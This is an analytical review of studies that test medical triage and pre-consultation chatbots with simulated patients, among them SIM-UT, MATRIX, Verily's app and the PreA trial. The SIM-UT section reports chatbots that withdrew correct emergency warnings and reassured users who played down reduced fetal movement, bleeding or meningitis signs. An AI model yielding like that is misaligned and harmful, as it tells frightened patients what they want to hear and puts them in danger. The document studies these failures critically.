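The program randomly chose how complete each transcript was, so a difference in results between full and sparse transcripts should come from the missing facts. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, read every transcript and recommended diagnoses, tests, drugs and follow-up. With a full history, GPT-5.2 listed the right diagnosis in 97.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 84.9%.

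| Result | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of it | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that it could not yet decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Emergencies given routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

When four fifths of the history was missing, the models were only slightly more likely to defer a decision about a scan or lumbar puncture, and they considered no more diagnoses than with the full history. Under-triage of emergencies rose about sixfold.

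Both models also repeated the error from the case of the woman with the headache. When a patient with a subarachnoid haemorrhage needed a lumbar puncture and the transcript contained 40% of the facts or fewer, the models always advised against the puncture, even when they had listed haemorrhage as a possible diagnosis. This happened in a dozen cases at most, since the whole set included only about 30 haemorrhages.

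Some features of the test may have exaggerated the under-triage. The follow-up question had no "cannot decide" option, although the questions about tests did, and its choices jumped from 48 hours to one month. Answer formats can produce errors, as the ChatGPT Health dispute showed. Every transcript also ended by stating that the neurological examination was normal, which is reassuring information that a person typing at home would not have. This statement makes up more of a short transcript than of a long one.

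Auger and Scott argue that clinicians become more cautious when information is missing. That is plausible, but they did not give the transcripts to any clinicians. Emergencies made up about a fifth of their cases, a much larger share than among ordinary headaches, so routine follow-up might be a reasonable recommendation after a sparse history in a real clinic. But a system that can ask another question doesn't have to guess, and guessing is especially risky when the patient may have a haemorrhage.

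### What the patient has not said

Sivanathan and colleagues rely heavily on these results. They call the missing skill "reasoning from silence", which means recognising that a symptom may be absent from the history only because nobody asked about it. A model that assumes the woman's headache came on gradually is treating missing information as reassuring evidence.

They argue that a clinician faced with a sparse history considers more diagnoses, investigates more readily and asks for what is missing. Auger and Scott's models did not do the first two. The test could not show whether the models would have asked for missing information, because the scripted doctor had already finished the interview.

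Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. They want a system instead to choose the question whose answer would most change what happens next. Whether the woman's pain is tight or throbbing would change little, but how fast it came on determines whether she goes to hospital that day.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports on a model that could ask patients questions. After training on simulated interviews, it did better than the untrained version when psychiatrists played the patients. With deliberately difficult simulated patients, training made unsafe behaviour less common but did not remove it. The remaining failures were mainly under-triage and missed red flags, and in some the model never asked the questions that would have uncovered a hidden crisis.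 A filter that scans replies for harmful text can't catch such an omission, because the replies contain nothing harmful.

Sivanathan and colleagues set three requirements for evidence that a system can triage patients without a clinician.

1. Testers must withhold facts on purpose and vary how much they withhold. They know the diagnosis and the right disposition, but the system does not.
2. The scoring must reflect the unequal cost of errors. It should count over-triage as well as missed emergencies, and reward a system that admits it doesn't know.
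3. Testers must validate the simulated patients before trusting them, first for face validity, then for distributional validity and finally for predictive validity. Until they have shown the last two, a good score is only a first hurdle.

Auger and Scott's test meets the first requirement well and the second in part. It does not meet the third, because they did not compare their transcripts with real ones and deliberately ignored how common each type of headache is. This matters little when the aim is to find faults, but it means that 42.9% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would miss emergencies in practice.

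Sivanathan's paper lists eight of its 13 authors at Atman Labs, though they declare no conflict of interest. Speedinvest's *LOOKING FOR A NEW ADVENTURE?*, a page for job seekers, describes Atman Labs as a commercial AI company that combines generative models with other techniques. The company could benefit from the argument that language models alone are not enough. That argument can be checked against Auger and Scott's data, which came from researchers with no declared interest.

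### Starting from the harm

Testers can look for faults by removing facts at random, or they can list the possible harms first and then write a test for each, as safety engineers often do. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) applied the second method to chatbots that take histories for routine care, such as check-ups after cataract surgery. The researchers work at the company Ufonia, the University of York and the NHS Improvement Academy.

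AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist listed 17 things a patient might do, such as mentioning a red flag, chatting about the weather or correcting the chatbot's summary. They described how the chatbot should respond, which gave 28 expected behaviours. They then used a set of keywords to work out how each behaviour could go wrong, and identified 40 hazardous scenarios. When a patient mentions a red flag, the hazards include ignoring it, offering false reassurance and failing to explain what the patient should do.

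A language model called PatBot played a patient in a scenario with the chatbot, and another model, BehvJudge, read the conversation and failed it if it found even one hazard. Lim and colleagues tested five models on 14 scenarios in each of 10 areas of medicine, running each scenario three times per model, for a total of 2,100 conversations.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 69% of its conversations, and the worst, Llama 3 8B, passed 20%. Across all five models, the pass rate was 81% when a patient asked whether the chatbot was human. It was 18% when the patient mentioned an emergency that the chatbot had instructions for, and 33% when the emergency was unrelated to the reason for the call.

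These two rates depend on the judge. Lim and colleagues tested it on 240 artificial conversations, 160 of which had a hazard written in. BehvJudge caught 99.9% of the hazardous ones and the ten clinicians caught 95%, but both also wrongly failed 16% of the safe ones. The judge's instructions included "err on the side of finding a hazard". False alarms at that rate would explain only a small part of the low pass rate, since a true pass rate of about 21% would appear as 18%.

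The list of hazards is a bigger concern. It includes "ungrounded" emergency advice, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance. But the chatbots were instructed to direct patients with any unlisted emergency to the emergency services, so a chatbot could fail for following its instructions. The clinicians worked from the same list, so their agreement with the judge can't rule this out. The low scores are a good reason to read the emergency conversations, but they don't show how often the chatbots would have endangered a patient.

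Lim and colleagues checked PatBot's realism in three steps. A human factors researcher, who studies how people interact with technology, first tested whether candidate models kept to their scripts and then ranked 28 of their conversations by realism. Finally, 13 members of the public compared extracts from four PatBot conversations with extracts from real phone calls about bone medication, without knowing which was which. Most of them found PatBot more realistic in three of the four pairs.

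They gave conflicting reasons. Some thought short, precise answers were realistic, and others thought real patients were vaguer. Lim and colleagues sensibly conclude that testers need a range of patients. But the comparison tests only face validity, as judged by lay people rather than clinicians. It also covers only routine calls, and nobody compared PatBot's emergencies with real ones.

### Warnings withdrawn when the patient plays a symptom down

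In one *MATRIX* scenario, the patient changes an answer to something less worrying, and the chatbot is meant to accept the change. This is right when the patient is correcting a mistake, but dangerous when they are frightened, can't afford to travel or want permission to wait.

Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, tested this kind of pressure on three WhatsApp chatbots built for real health programmes:

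- In South Africa, a chatbot helps teachers and parents recognise hearing problems in children.
- In Kenya, a chatbot coaches women with diabetes on diet and exercise, including during pregnancy.
- In India, a chatbot decides whether people with lung problems can safely join an eight-week rehabilitation programme.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users. Each simulated user combined a persona, such as a single mother with little money, with a scenario, such as a warning sign that comes up during a question about diet. Local teams compared the personas with samples of real conversations until they judged the personas representative. Users played by models tend to be too cooperative, so the researchers instructed them to push back. Users could send up to ten messages, and their languages included a mixture of Hindi and English. The tests produced more than 5,000 turns. The researchers ran each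 chatbot on two models, one of which was always MedGemma, a Google model trained for medicine.

The chatbot repeatedly recognised an emergency and gave the right warning, then withdrew it when the user played the symptom down. One simulated user, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. Another had bled at 18 weeks, and the chatbot accepted her suggestion that sex was the cause and that it was fine now. A simulated parent in South Africa described possible meningitis in a child, then said the light was bothering him less, and the chatbot called this "wonderful news".

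A few movements and bleeding that has stopped are both new facts, although Mittal and colleagues say that the users added no new clinical information. Neither fact makes it safe to wait, so this still counts as a failure.

The chatbot's developers might never learn of such failures from satisfaction ratings, because someone who wants to hear that she can stay at home will probably find the reply helpful.

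### Fixes and retests

Some of the failures came from the software around the model. In Kenya, passing a concern to a clinician ended the session and returned the user to the main menu. When one simulated new mother then wrote about voices telling her to harm her baby, her message went to the menu instead of the model or a human. In another conversation, a polite reply from the user closed the session while a concern about her blood pressure was unresolved.

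The developers strengthened the models' instructions and changed the software. The software can no longer close a conversation with an urgent concern unresolved, and it now passes such cases to a queue for human operators. The developers also corrected the rules for sending emergency alerts, which had left out pregnancy. Changing the instructions alone had not solved these problems.

In Kenya, the chatbot at first kept to its warning in only 2 of the 9 scenarios in which users played down a symptom. After the changes, it did so in all 9 with either model. The user who had bled at 18 weeks tried six arguments in a row, including that she was in no pain and that her partner was at work, and the chatbot told her to go to hospital each time. In India, the number of people the chatbot wrongly accepted onto the programme fell from 4 of 18 to none of 14.

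The South African chatbot improved less. It refused seven times to tell the parent that the child with possible meningitis could wait until morning, but it never advised anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon. A child with those symptoms needs emergency care, so this was still under-triage.

The retests show that the developers fixed the problems that caused these failures. They are weaker evidence of how the systems would respond to arguments nobody has tried yet, because the researchers used the failures to guide the changes and added new scenarios as they went. In Kenya, the set grew from 15 to 55 scenarios, and Mittal and colleagues warn that scores from different rounds are not strictly comparable.

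They also state other limits. A single clinician set the correct triage levels in Kenya and South Africa, and the evaluation team and the Kenyan clinical lead disagreed about how serious one error was. The same Claude model played the users and judged the conversations, and one version of the Indian chatbot also ran on Claude. Real conversations are longer and more varied than the simulated ones, so the chatbots still need monitoring in use. The developers also have to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes.

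The two lead authors work for UserTrace, which sells simulated testing of chatbots, including those on WhatsApp, according to its listing on GetApp. Future Tools' *UserTrace* lists the product as paid. The other four authors work for the organisations behind the three chatbots or for Turn.io, the platform that hosts them. All six therefore benefit from a report that testing found faults and developers fixed them. The published exchanges are still persuasive, because any clinician can read them and see that the warning disappeared.

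### A product that missed its own limits

Most of these tests set no standard that a system had to meet. Verily Health, an American company, set one for its Personal Health Assistant, an app that asks adults about their symptoms and recommends immediate care, non-urgent follow-up or self-care. Patwardhan (2026) reports in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* that the app failed on two of the three main measures.

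The company froze one version of the app, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and tested it on 772 artificial cases based on a published set of telephone triage protocols for nurses. A model played each patient and disclosed details of the case only when the app asked. Panels of five physicians judged how urgent each case was without seeing the app's advice. The panel's most common answer counted as correct, and ties generally went to the more urgent level.

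The company had set its limits in advance. The app could pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, was below the limit.

| Error | Measured rate (95% interval) | Limit | Rate where all physicians agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases under-triaged | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | 5% | 1.0% |
| Non-urgent cases under-triaged | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | 15% | 4.3% |
| Over-triage | 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) | 30% | 1.0% |

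The app under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases, and the company's rule allowed at most 11. Both under-triage intervals include their limits, so the true rates could be slightly below the limits, but the company could not show that they were, as its rule required.

The last column suggests that part of the problem lies in the labels. Where all the physicians agreed that a case was urgent, the app missed 3 of 312. The other 25 misses were among the 94 urgent cases on which they disagreed. Some of those may be defensible advice that a narrow vote marked as wrong, but borderline cases are also where people most need good advice. The tie rule does not explain the failure, because the miss rate was still 5.6% when ties were resolved towards the less urgent level.

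When the app advised anything short of immediate care, the physicians almost always agreed that its list of possible conditions included a suitable one, but they could see the list when they gave that opinion. The app's list shared at least one condition with a physician's independent list in 76% of comparisons.

All the authors worked for Verily Health and held shares in it. If anything, this makes the result more credible, because the company published a failure it had good reason to withhold.

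### Why a failure tells more than a pass

If Verily's app had passed, the reason could have been that it was safe or that the simulated patients were too easy. Patwardhan lists several ways they were easy. The app started with details of each patient's recent diagnoses, laboratory results and visits to doctors, which many real users would not have. The cases came from standard protocols, and the simulated patient kept to the case description, while real users may not describe their condition as faithfully.

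If an app misses urgent cases when the patient is clear and the history is complete, it will probably miss at least as many when the patient is unclear or the history is incomplete. Developers can also read the conversation in which the app failed and find a fault to fix, whereas a pass doesn't show them which patients they forgot to test.

This reasoning works only for failures that the system caused, and it doesn't show how often they would happen in real use. Verily chose its cases so that just over half were urgent, and Mittal's simulated users pushed back far more persistently than most people would.

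### Faults that come from the test

A simulated patient can give the system false information. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), the simulated patient for one of two triage tools could only answer yes or no, and answered no about any symptom that the record did not mention. The tool did not use these answers to determine urgency, so they did not affect its triage score. In a test where they did, a patient whose symptoms began suddenly would deny it if the record left that out, and the tool could be marked down for an error caused by the false answer.

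The expected triage level can also be wrong. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) reports that a model's triage matched the expected level for only 47% of 368 patients in a simulated outpatient clinic. But 120 of these patients were written to look mild despite a medical history that made their cases more serious. The model raised the urgency for 118 of them, as intended, and these counted as over-triage because the expected level reflected only the visible symptoms. Among the other patients, agreement was 69%, although the model still under-triaged about a quarter of them.

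Some failures come from the test setup. In the first three rounds of the Kenyan tests, all the simulated users wrote from the same WhatsApp contact, and the chatbot carried one user's conversation over into the next. The researchers noticed the problem when it addressed a farmer as a new mother. They separated the sessions before the fourth round and caution readers about every earlier score.

Testers can check for such errors before they report a failure. They can show a clinician only what the system saw and ask for a disposition, since a system isn't at fault for missing a fact it could not have learned. If the clinician also sends the patient home, the label or the simulated patient needs correcting. Testers can also change the suspect part of the test, such as the answer options or the judge's instructions, and run the same case again. A failure that survives both checks is probably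 real. Developers should then fix it even if no actual patient has triggered it yet, because the first one who does could have a haemorrhage.

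## PreA: a randomised trial in two Chinese hospitals

Simulated patients can also help developers choose between versions of a system before real patients use it. A team at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences and several partner institutions did this with PreA (short for "pre-assessment"), a chatbot that questions people before they see a hospital specialist. The team then tested the chosen version in a randomised trial, which had a comparison group, unlike AMIE's single-arm study in Boston. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the selection and the trial.

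### What PreA does

Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without first seeing a family doctor who could take a history and write a referral. PreA does both. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and follows detailed written instructions. Patients, or relatives answering for them, type or speak on a phone.

PreA first asks about the problem, with a target of eight to ten exchanges. It then suggests one to three diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and writes a referral report. The report covers the history, symptoms, suggested tests, possible diagnoses and treatments, and ends with a short summary. Tao and colleagues do not list a level of urgency among the report's contents, so the trial tested pre-diagnosis, not triage.

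The researchers developed PreA with the kinds of people who would use it. In the first stage, 120 patients and caregivers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces tried to provoke harmful, biased or unsuitable answers, and the team revised the instructions. These participants said that time was short, so the team limited the number of exchanges. They also said that ordinary clinical notes often leave out a patient's other illnesses, so PreA's report includes them.

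### The simulated experiment

In the second stage, a language model played the patient. Language models wrote 600 patient profiles based on real cases, half of which needed more than one specialty, and five clinicians agreed that every profile was medically plausible. The model playing the patient was instructed to imitate people with little health knowledge and to reproduce difficulties that the community participants had described. The team used 300 profiles to refine PreA and kept the other 300 for an experiment.

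The experiment tested whether PreA should also learn from local doctors. The researchers recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres in the same 11 provinces, then fine-tuned a copy of PreA by training its underlying model further on the transcripts. Both versions interviewed the 300 unused simulated patients, and experts rated the referral reports from one to five without knowing which version had written them.

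| Part of the report | Co-designed PreA | The same version, fine-tuned on local dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Tests ordered | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The fine-tuned version reproduced the habits of rushed doctors. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and suggested no tests in 39%, sometimes did not ask the patient's age or sex, and had a less friendly tone. The researchers therefore used the co-designed version in the trial.

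That was probably the right choice, because the gap in diagnosis is more than two points on a five-point scale. But the experiment favoured the co-designed version, because the team had already refined it on profiles from the same batch and the experts came from the panels that had scored it during development. Fine-tuning also overrode the written instructions wherever the two conflicted, so it undid part of the co-design.

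The experiment shows that adding raw transcripts made PreA worse. This finding is narrower than the paper's claim that co-design is the more effective strategy. Basu (2026) makes a similar point in a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, and treats the result as a hypothesis for later studies.

The fine-tuned version was never tested with real patients, so nobody knows whether they would have produced the same ranking. Using simulated patients to choose between the versions was still sensible, because the trial would have measured the chosen version's performance even if it had been the weaker one.

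### Shorter consultations and better ratings

Between February and April 2025, staff approached people in the waiting rooms of two university hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 of them to three groups. One group used PreA alone, one used it with help from a medical assistant, and one did not use it. The analysis included 2,069 people, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. The trial excluded people with psychological disorders and anyone whose condition the team considered unsuitable for a chatbot conversation.

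People who used PreA alone spent about three and a half minutes on it. The specialist then read the report on the patient's phone, usually for about 15 seconds. For patients who had not used PreA, the specialist's report gave only age and sex.

| Main outcome | PreA alone | No PreA | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | PreA's platform and hospital records |
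| How much the report helped to coordinate care (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | Specialists, who could see which report they had |
| Ease of communication (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | Patients and carers, who knew whether they had used PreA |

The consultations were 76 seconds shorter, or about 29%. The reduction held across age groups, education levels, incomes and both hospitals. Specialists spent about 11 extra seconds reading the longer report, so they saved roughly a minute per patient. This is good evidence for premise 2, that taking histories takes time a model could save, at least in hospitals like these.

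Specialists in the trial also saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to the trial, so those who took part may have been faster anyway.

Basu correctly objects that part of the saving is work moved onto patients, who spent longer with PreA than the doctor saved. But patients of the participating doctors waited about 34 minutes on average, so many of them may have used mostly time they would have spent waiting anyway. The objection would be stronger if patients had to do the interview at home or during working hours.

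The two ratings are weaker evidence. Patients may have rated the visit more highly because it involved something new and they received extra attention. The specialists were comparing a full report with one that was almost empty, and Basu notes that nearly any structured report would be rated higher in that comparison. The paper describes the specialists' ratings as 113% higher, which is clearer as a gain of about two points on a five-point scale.

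### Agreement with the specialists

After the trial, the researchers compared PreA's reports with the specialists' own notes for 576 patients who had used it. The two agreed on the history in 65.8% of cases, on the diagnosis in 66.7% and on tests in 70.7%. They disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7%, depending on the item. In the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing to compare, so agreement was above 90% where a comparison was possible.

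This figure overstates how often PreA was right. PreA could list three diagnoses, and a match with any accepted alternative counted as agreement. The specialists had also read PreA's suggestions before writing their notes, as many of the clinicians in Boston had done with AMIE's. Finally, a diagnosis made in three minutes is not a reliable standard, since neither the specialist nor PreA would have known about any test results that arrived later.

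Expert raters also scored PreA's reports much higher than the specialists' notes, for example 4.49 against 2.49 for diagnosis. But the comparison included blank notes, and a busy doctor's note serves a different purpose from a referral report. A more complete report may also still contain the wrong diagnosis.

### Did the specialists copy PreA?

If doctors simply accept a model's suggestions, they can't catch its mistakes, and premise 5 fails. The researchers limited direct copying by showing the report on the patient's phone, so doctors could not paste its text into the record. They then trained a program to distinguish the notes on patients who had used PreA from those on patients who had not.

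The program could not reliably identify the PreA notes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA guesses that were correct, was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers judged this no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not adopt PreA's suggestions directly.

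Comparing notes gives only weak evidence about whether specialists relied on PreA, because a specialist can accept a suggested diagnosis and record it in their own words. PreA's suggestions may also usually match what the specialist would have written anyway, in which case the notes would look alike whether or not anyone relied on them. The dangerous cases are the few in which PreA is wrong and the specialist follows it, and a comparison of whole groups of notes would probably miss these.

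The specialists' answers also suggest some influence. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Basu would prefer a direct record of whether doctors accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion.

### Nobody counted missed emergencies

The trial did not check diagnoses against later results or an independent expert's diagnosis. It did not record missed emergencies, repeat visits or harm to patients. Its main outcomes were measures of time and people's opinions, which a dangerous omission might not affect.

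If the woman with the headache had taken part and PreA had not asked how the pain began, the specialist would have read a tidy report suggesting migraine and had about three minutes to ask the missing question. If the specialist had not asked it either, the trial would have recorded a short consultation and probably a satisfied patient. A doctor might sometimes have used the minute that PreA saves to catch its mistake. The trial gives no reason to think this happened often, but it could not have detected it.

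### What the staff-assisted group can show

Results were about the same whether or not a medical assistant helped. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes without help and 3.17 with it, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously.

The result supports that conclusion only in the sense that people can use the chatbot without someone beside them, so hospitals would not need to pay for assistants. The assistants guided patients through the chatbot and offered technical support, and the paper does not describe them checking its medical advice. Comparing the two groups therefore shows the value of help with the tool, not of clinical supervision.

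All patients in both groups then saw a specialist, so the trial did not test PreA without a doctor. The assistants could have prevented some medical errors without changing the measured outcomes, because the trial did not measure errors. The researchers chose the number of participants to compare PreA alone with no PreA, so the trial may have been too small to detect a difference between the two PreA groups.

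### Other health systems

Basu cites a review of 67 countries in which average consultations ranged from under one minute to more than 22. Consultations in the trial averaged 4.4 minutes, near the short end. A doctor with so little time may benefit greatly from having the patient's history in advance, or may cut short an explanation that the patient needed. A hospital with 15-minute appointments can't expect to shorten them by 29%, because much of a longer visit is spent examining the patient and discussing treatment.

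The near-empty control report similarly limits the result. It fairly represented usual care in these hospitals, where patients arrive without a referral. In countries where patients bring a letter from their family doctor, PreA would have to improve on that letter. The trial also cannot show that a language model was necessary, since a printed questionnaire might have saved some of the same time.

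There is a commercial interest too. The technology company Tencent provided computing and technical support, and according to Basu the developers are discussing commercial licences. Basu, who works for an American health organisation, considers the trial one of the more rigorous of its kind and recommends using such tools under clinicians' supervision. Tao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they had already described the evidence as preliminary in their paper and called for larger trials with longer follow-up.

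### Other trials of tools used before a visit

A team that overlaps with PreA's ran a second trial, which allows a rare comparison between simulated and real patients. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave a chatbot for general health advice to 2,113 people across the same number of provinces. Half first used e-learning modules, including short videos on how to talk to the chatbot. The main outcome was how well people understood their health needs, as judged from their conversations.

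The modules raised that score by 1.25 points in an earlier experiment with simulated patients, but by only 0.61 in the trial. The gains on another measure, how well the length of the consultation suited the user, were 1.03 and 0.45. If the scales were the same, as they appear to be, the simulated results were in the right direction but overestimated the modules' benefit roughly twofold. Two measures from one experiment can't establish a general rule. The trial also had no usual-care group, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

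Another Chinese trial found that a chatbot can change treatment even when the doctor gets no report from it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before outpatient appointments at a hospital in Sichuan. They compared 11,666 visits, and only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it.

Even so, the offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. The chatbot's advice also favoured tests over medicines. It usually attached warnings to medicines, but recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of the replies that discussed them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They could not tell whether patients were better off, because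 some of the prescriptions and tests may have been unnecessary.

PreA's copying test used about 300 notes per group, far too few to detect a 2.7-point change in testing like this one. Such a change among PreA's patients could have gone unnoticed.

Patients offered the Sichuan chatbot reported lower satisfaction and less willingness to follow the doctor's advice, whereas PreA's patients were more satisfied. Only 13% of patients answered the Sichuan survey, so the finding is tentative. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because PreA supports the doctor's work, while their Sichuan chatbot advised only the patient. A patient who arrives with independent advice has more reason to disagree with the doctor.

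In the American trial by Tan and colleagues, 73.8% of people felt prepared for their visit after using the structured assistant, compared with 57.0% after using the plain chatbot. Only 59 people reported on an actual appointment two weeks later. About 70% in each group said they had raised the topics they had prepared, so the trial can't show that feeling better prepared led to a better visit.

Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, registered a small trial of about 150 visits in China, designed to measure what the PreA trial did not. In one group, the doctor gets a summary of the patient's answers. In another, the doctor also gets a suggested diagnosis and plan. The third group follows the usual procedure. An expert supplies the correct diagnosis, and the researchers record whether each doctor uses, edits or discards the model's draft.

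The trial was due to end in April 2026, and its registration lists no results. With about 50 visits per group, the trial could detect only large differences in accuracy, and missed emergencies would probably be too few to compare. But it could show whether adding a diagnosis to the summary makes doctors more accurate or only more likely to agree with the model.

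## Larger studies in use: symptom interviews, telemedicine and Kenyan clinics

The patients in the Boston and PreA studies were all about to see a clinician. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom are at home and may not have decided whether to see anyone. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited some of these people through the app for Google's Fitbit activity trackers. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 40,000 American users enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. These users described whatever was bothering them, so the case mix was much closer to everyday illness than the journal puzzles used to test MAI-DxO.

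### Letting the model lead

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot, each with different written instructions.

| Version | What the instructions told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Open chat | Keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses, with the user leading |
| Fixed questions | Ask a standard set within six turns, covering where the symptom is, when it began, how bad it is, what it feels like, how often it comes, what changes it, and existing risks |
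| Flexible questions | Cover the same ground in its own words and skip what is irrelevant |
| Free interview, running list | Choose its own questions and show an updated list of diagnoses at every turn |
| Free interview, final list | Choose its own questions and give the list only at the end |

A version counted as correct if the participant's diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the open chat, and each was more accurate than it. The two that asked standard questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the model collect information before answering therefore seems to matter more than the exact list of questions.

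This is good evidence for premise 4, because the symptoms were real and the random assignment isolates the effect of asking. It also suggests that an interview can recover some of the facts that participants in the Oxford study failed to pass on. But a standard question can still miss the decisive fact. If a chatbot asked the woman with the headache when it began, she could truthfully answer "yesterday" and never mention that the pain peaked within seconds.

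Random assignment doesn't remove every bias here, because the accuracy figures include only people who finished a chat and later reported a diagnosis. Impatient or very ill people may drop out of a longer interview. The open chat also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and newer models may ask more questions without special instructions.

### Where the diagnoses came from

The correct answer in this study was the diagnosis participants said a healthcare provider had given them. The app asked for it at the end of the chat, and again two weeks later if the participant had not yet seen anyone. Only 1,228 people, or 9% of those who completed a chat, supplied a usable diagnosis. Nobody checked these against medical records, and Breda and colleagues accept that some participants may have misreported their diagnosis or given an outdated one.

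Some people already had their diagnosis when they opened the chat, and some had lived with the illness for years. They would probably describe it more clearly than someone with a new symptom, which makes the model's task easier.

The researchers also discarded conversations in which the user typed fewer than ten words, and used Gemini to remove those that seemed impossible to diagnose. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing diagnoses, but they remove people who say too little, whom a triage system is most likely to misjudge. The study also has no diagnosis for anyone who read the chatbot's suggestions and stayed at home.

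People who reported a diagnosis closely resembled the other participants in age, weight and type of illness, though a smaller share were men (23% against 31%). This similarity is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the two groups were equally good at describing symptoms.

Fitbit users are not typical Americans, so the researchers also recruited 1,509 people through a survey company. The model's first five suggestions included the reported diagnosis for 72.6% of this group, compared with 77.7% of the Fitbit users. But the survey group filled in a structured questionnaire instead of chatting, so the comparison tests how well the model diagnoses from written answers and provides little evidence of how well it interviews.

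The trackers offered a partial check that did not rely on anyone's memory. The model's first suggestion for 1,546 participants was a respiratory infection, and their heart rate and sleep had shifted from their usual patterns in the days before they opened the chat, so many of them must have been ill. But a change in heart rate cannot confirm that the model chose the right infection, and triage has to distinguish a cold from pneumonia.

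### Clinicians reading the same chats

Three family physicians took turns reviewing 517 of the conversations. For each conversation, two of them read the transcript with the chatbot's diagnoses blacked out, and each wrote a list of five possible diagnoses without looking anything up. The third ranked the two lists and the chatbot's without knowing who had written which, then saw the diagnosis the participant had reported and marked where it appeared in each list.

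The physicians ranked the chatbot's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The chatbot's list was also more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56. In this kind of paired test, the ratio is based only on cases in which one list contained the reported diagnosis and the other did not. For every 100 cases in which only the clinician's list contained it, there were about 256 in which only the chatbot's list did.

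Most of that lead came from conversations in which the physicians felt unsure of their own lists. Where they felt confident, they and the chatbot did about equally well.

Breda and colleagues conclude that the system's performance from interview to diagnosis is "superior to board certified clinicians". Their design does not support that, because no clinician interviewed anyone. The physicians worked from the answers to someone else's questions and might have asked different ones. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the effect is small, since the chatbot kept its lead on the most complete conversations. That is a fair argument about interpreting answers, which is also where AMIE's advantage lay in Tu and colleagues' study with patient-actors.

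For triage, the larger gap is that the study scored lists of diagnoses and not dispositions.

### A threshold that removes the doubtful cases

A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure. In *From Concept to Clinic* (2026), Saenz, Schumacher and colleagues evaluated an autonomous system of this kind for primary care by telemedicine. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which its confidence passed a threshold set in advance. In the excluded encounters, the two agreed 87.0% of the time.

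The threshold removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one. This is a better result than AMIE's in Boston, where the model's stated confidence did not predict whether it was right. Confidence may be a usable signal in only some systems, so each developer has to test it.

The 96.3% is still not what a clinic would see across all its patients. If the threshold lets through a share *c* of the encounters, then

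overall agreement = *c* × 96.3% + (1 − *c*) × 87.0%

Overall agreement would be 94.4% with *c* at 80% and 91.7% with *c* at 50%. A developer can raise the headline figure by setting a stricter threshold, but a clinician then has to see more of the patients. A score for cases above a threshold therefore means little without the share of patients it covers and a plan for the rest.

About 18% of the unrelated diagnoses also passed the threshold. These are the dangerous errors, because a system with high confidence in a diagnosis would not refer the patient to anyone. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that triage needs confidence that the dangerous alternatives have been excluded, which is different from confidence in the most likely diagnosis.

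Before the threshold applied, the entry criteria had already limited the study to encounters that concerned a single problem and ended in a reasonably definite diagnostic impression. So even the 87.0% comes from the clearer cases and leaves out people with several unrelated complaints and, presumably, those whose clinician was still uncertain at the end.

A clinic could apply the confidence threshold to live patients but not the second entry criterion, because nobody knows at the start of a visit whether it will end in a definite diagnosis.

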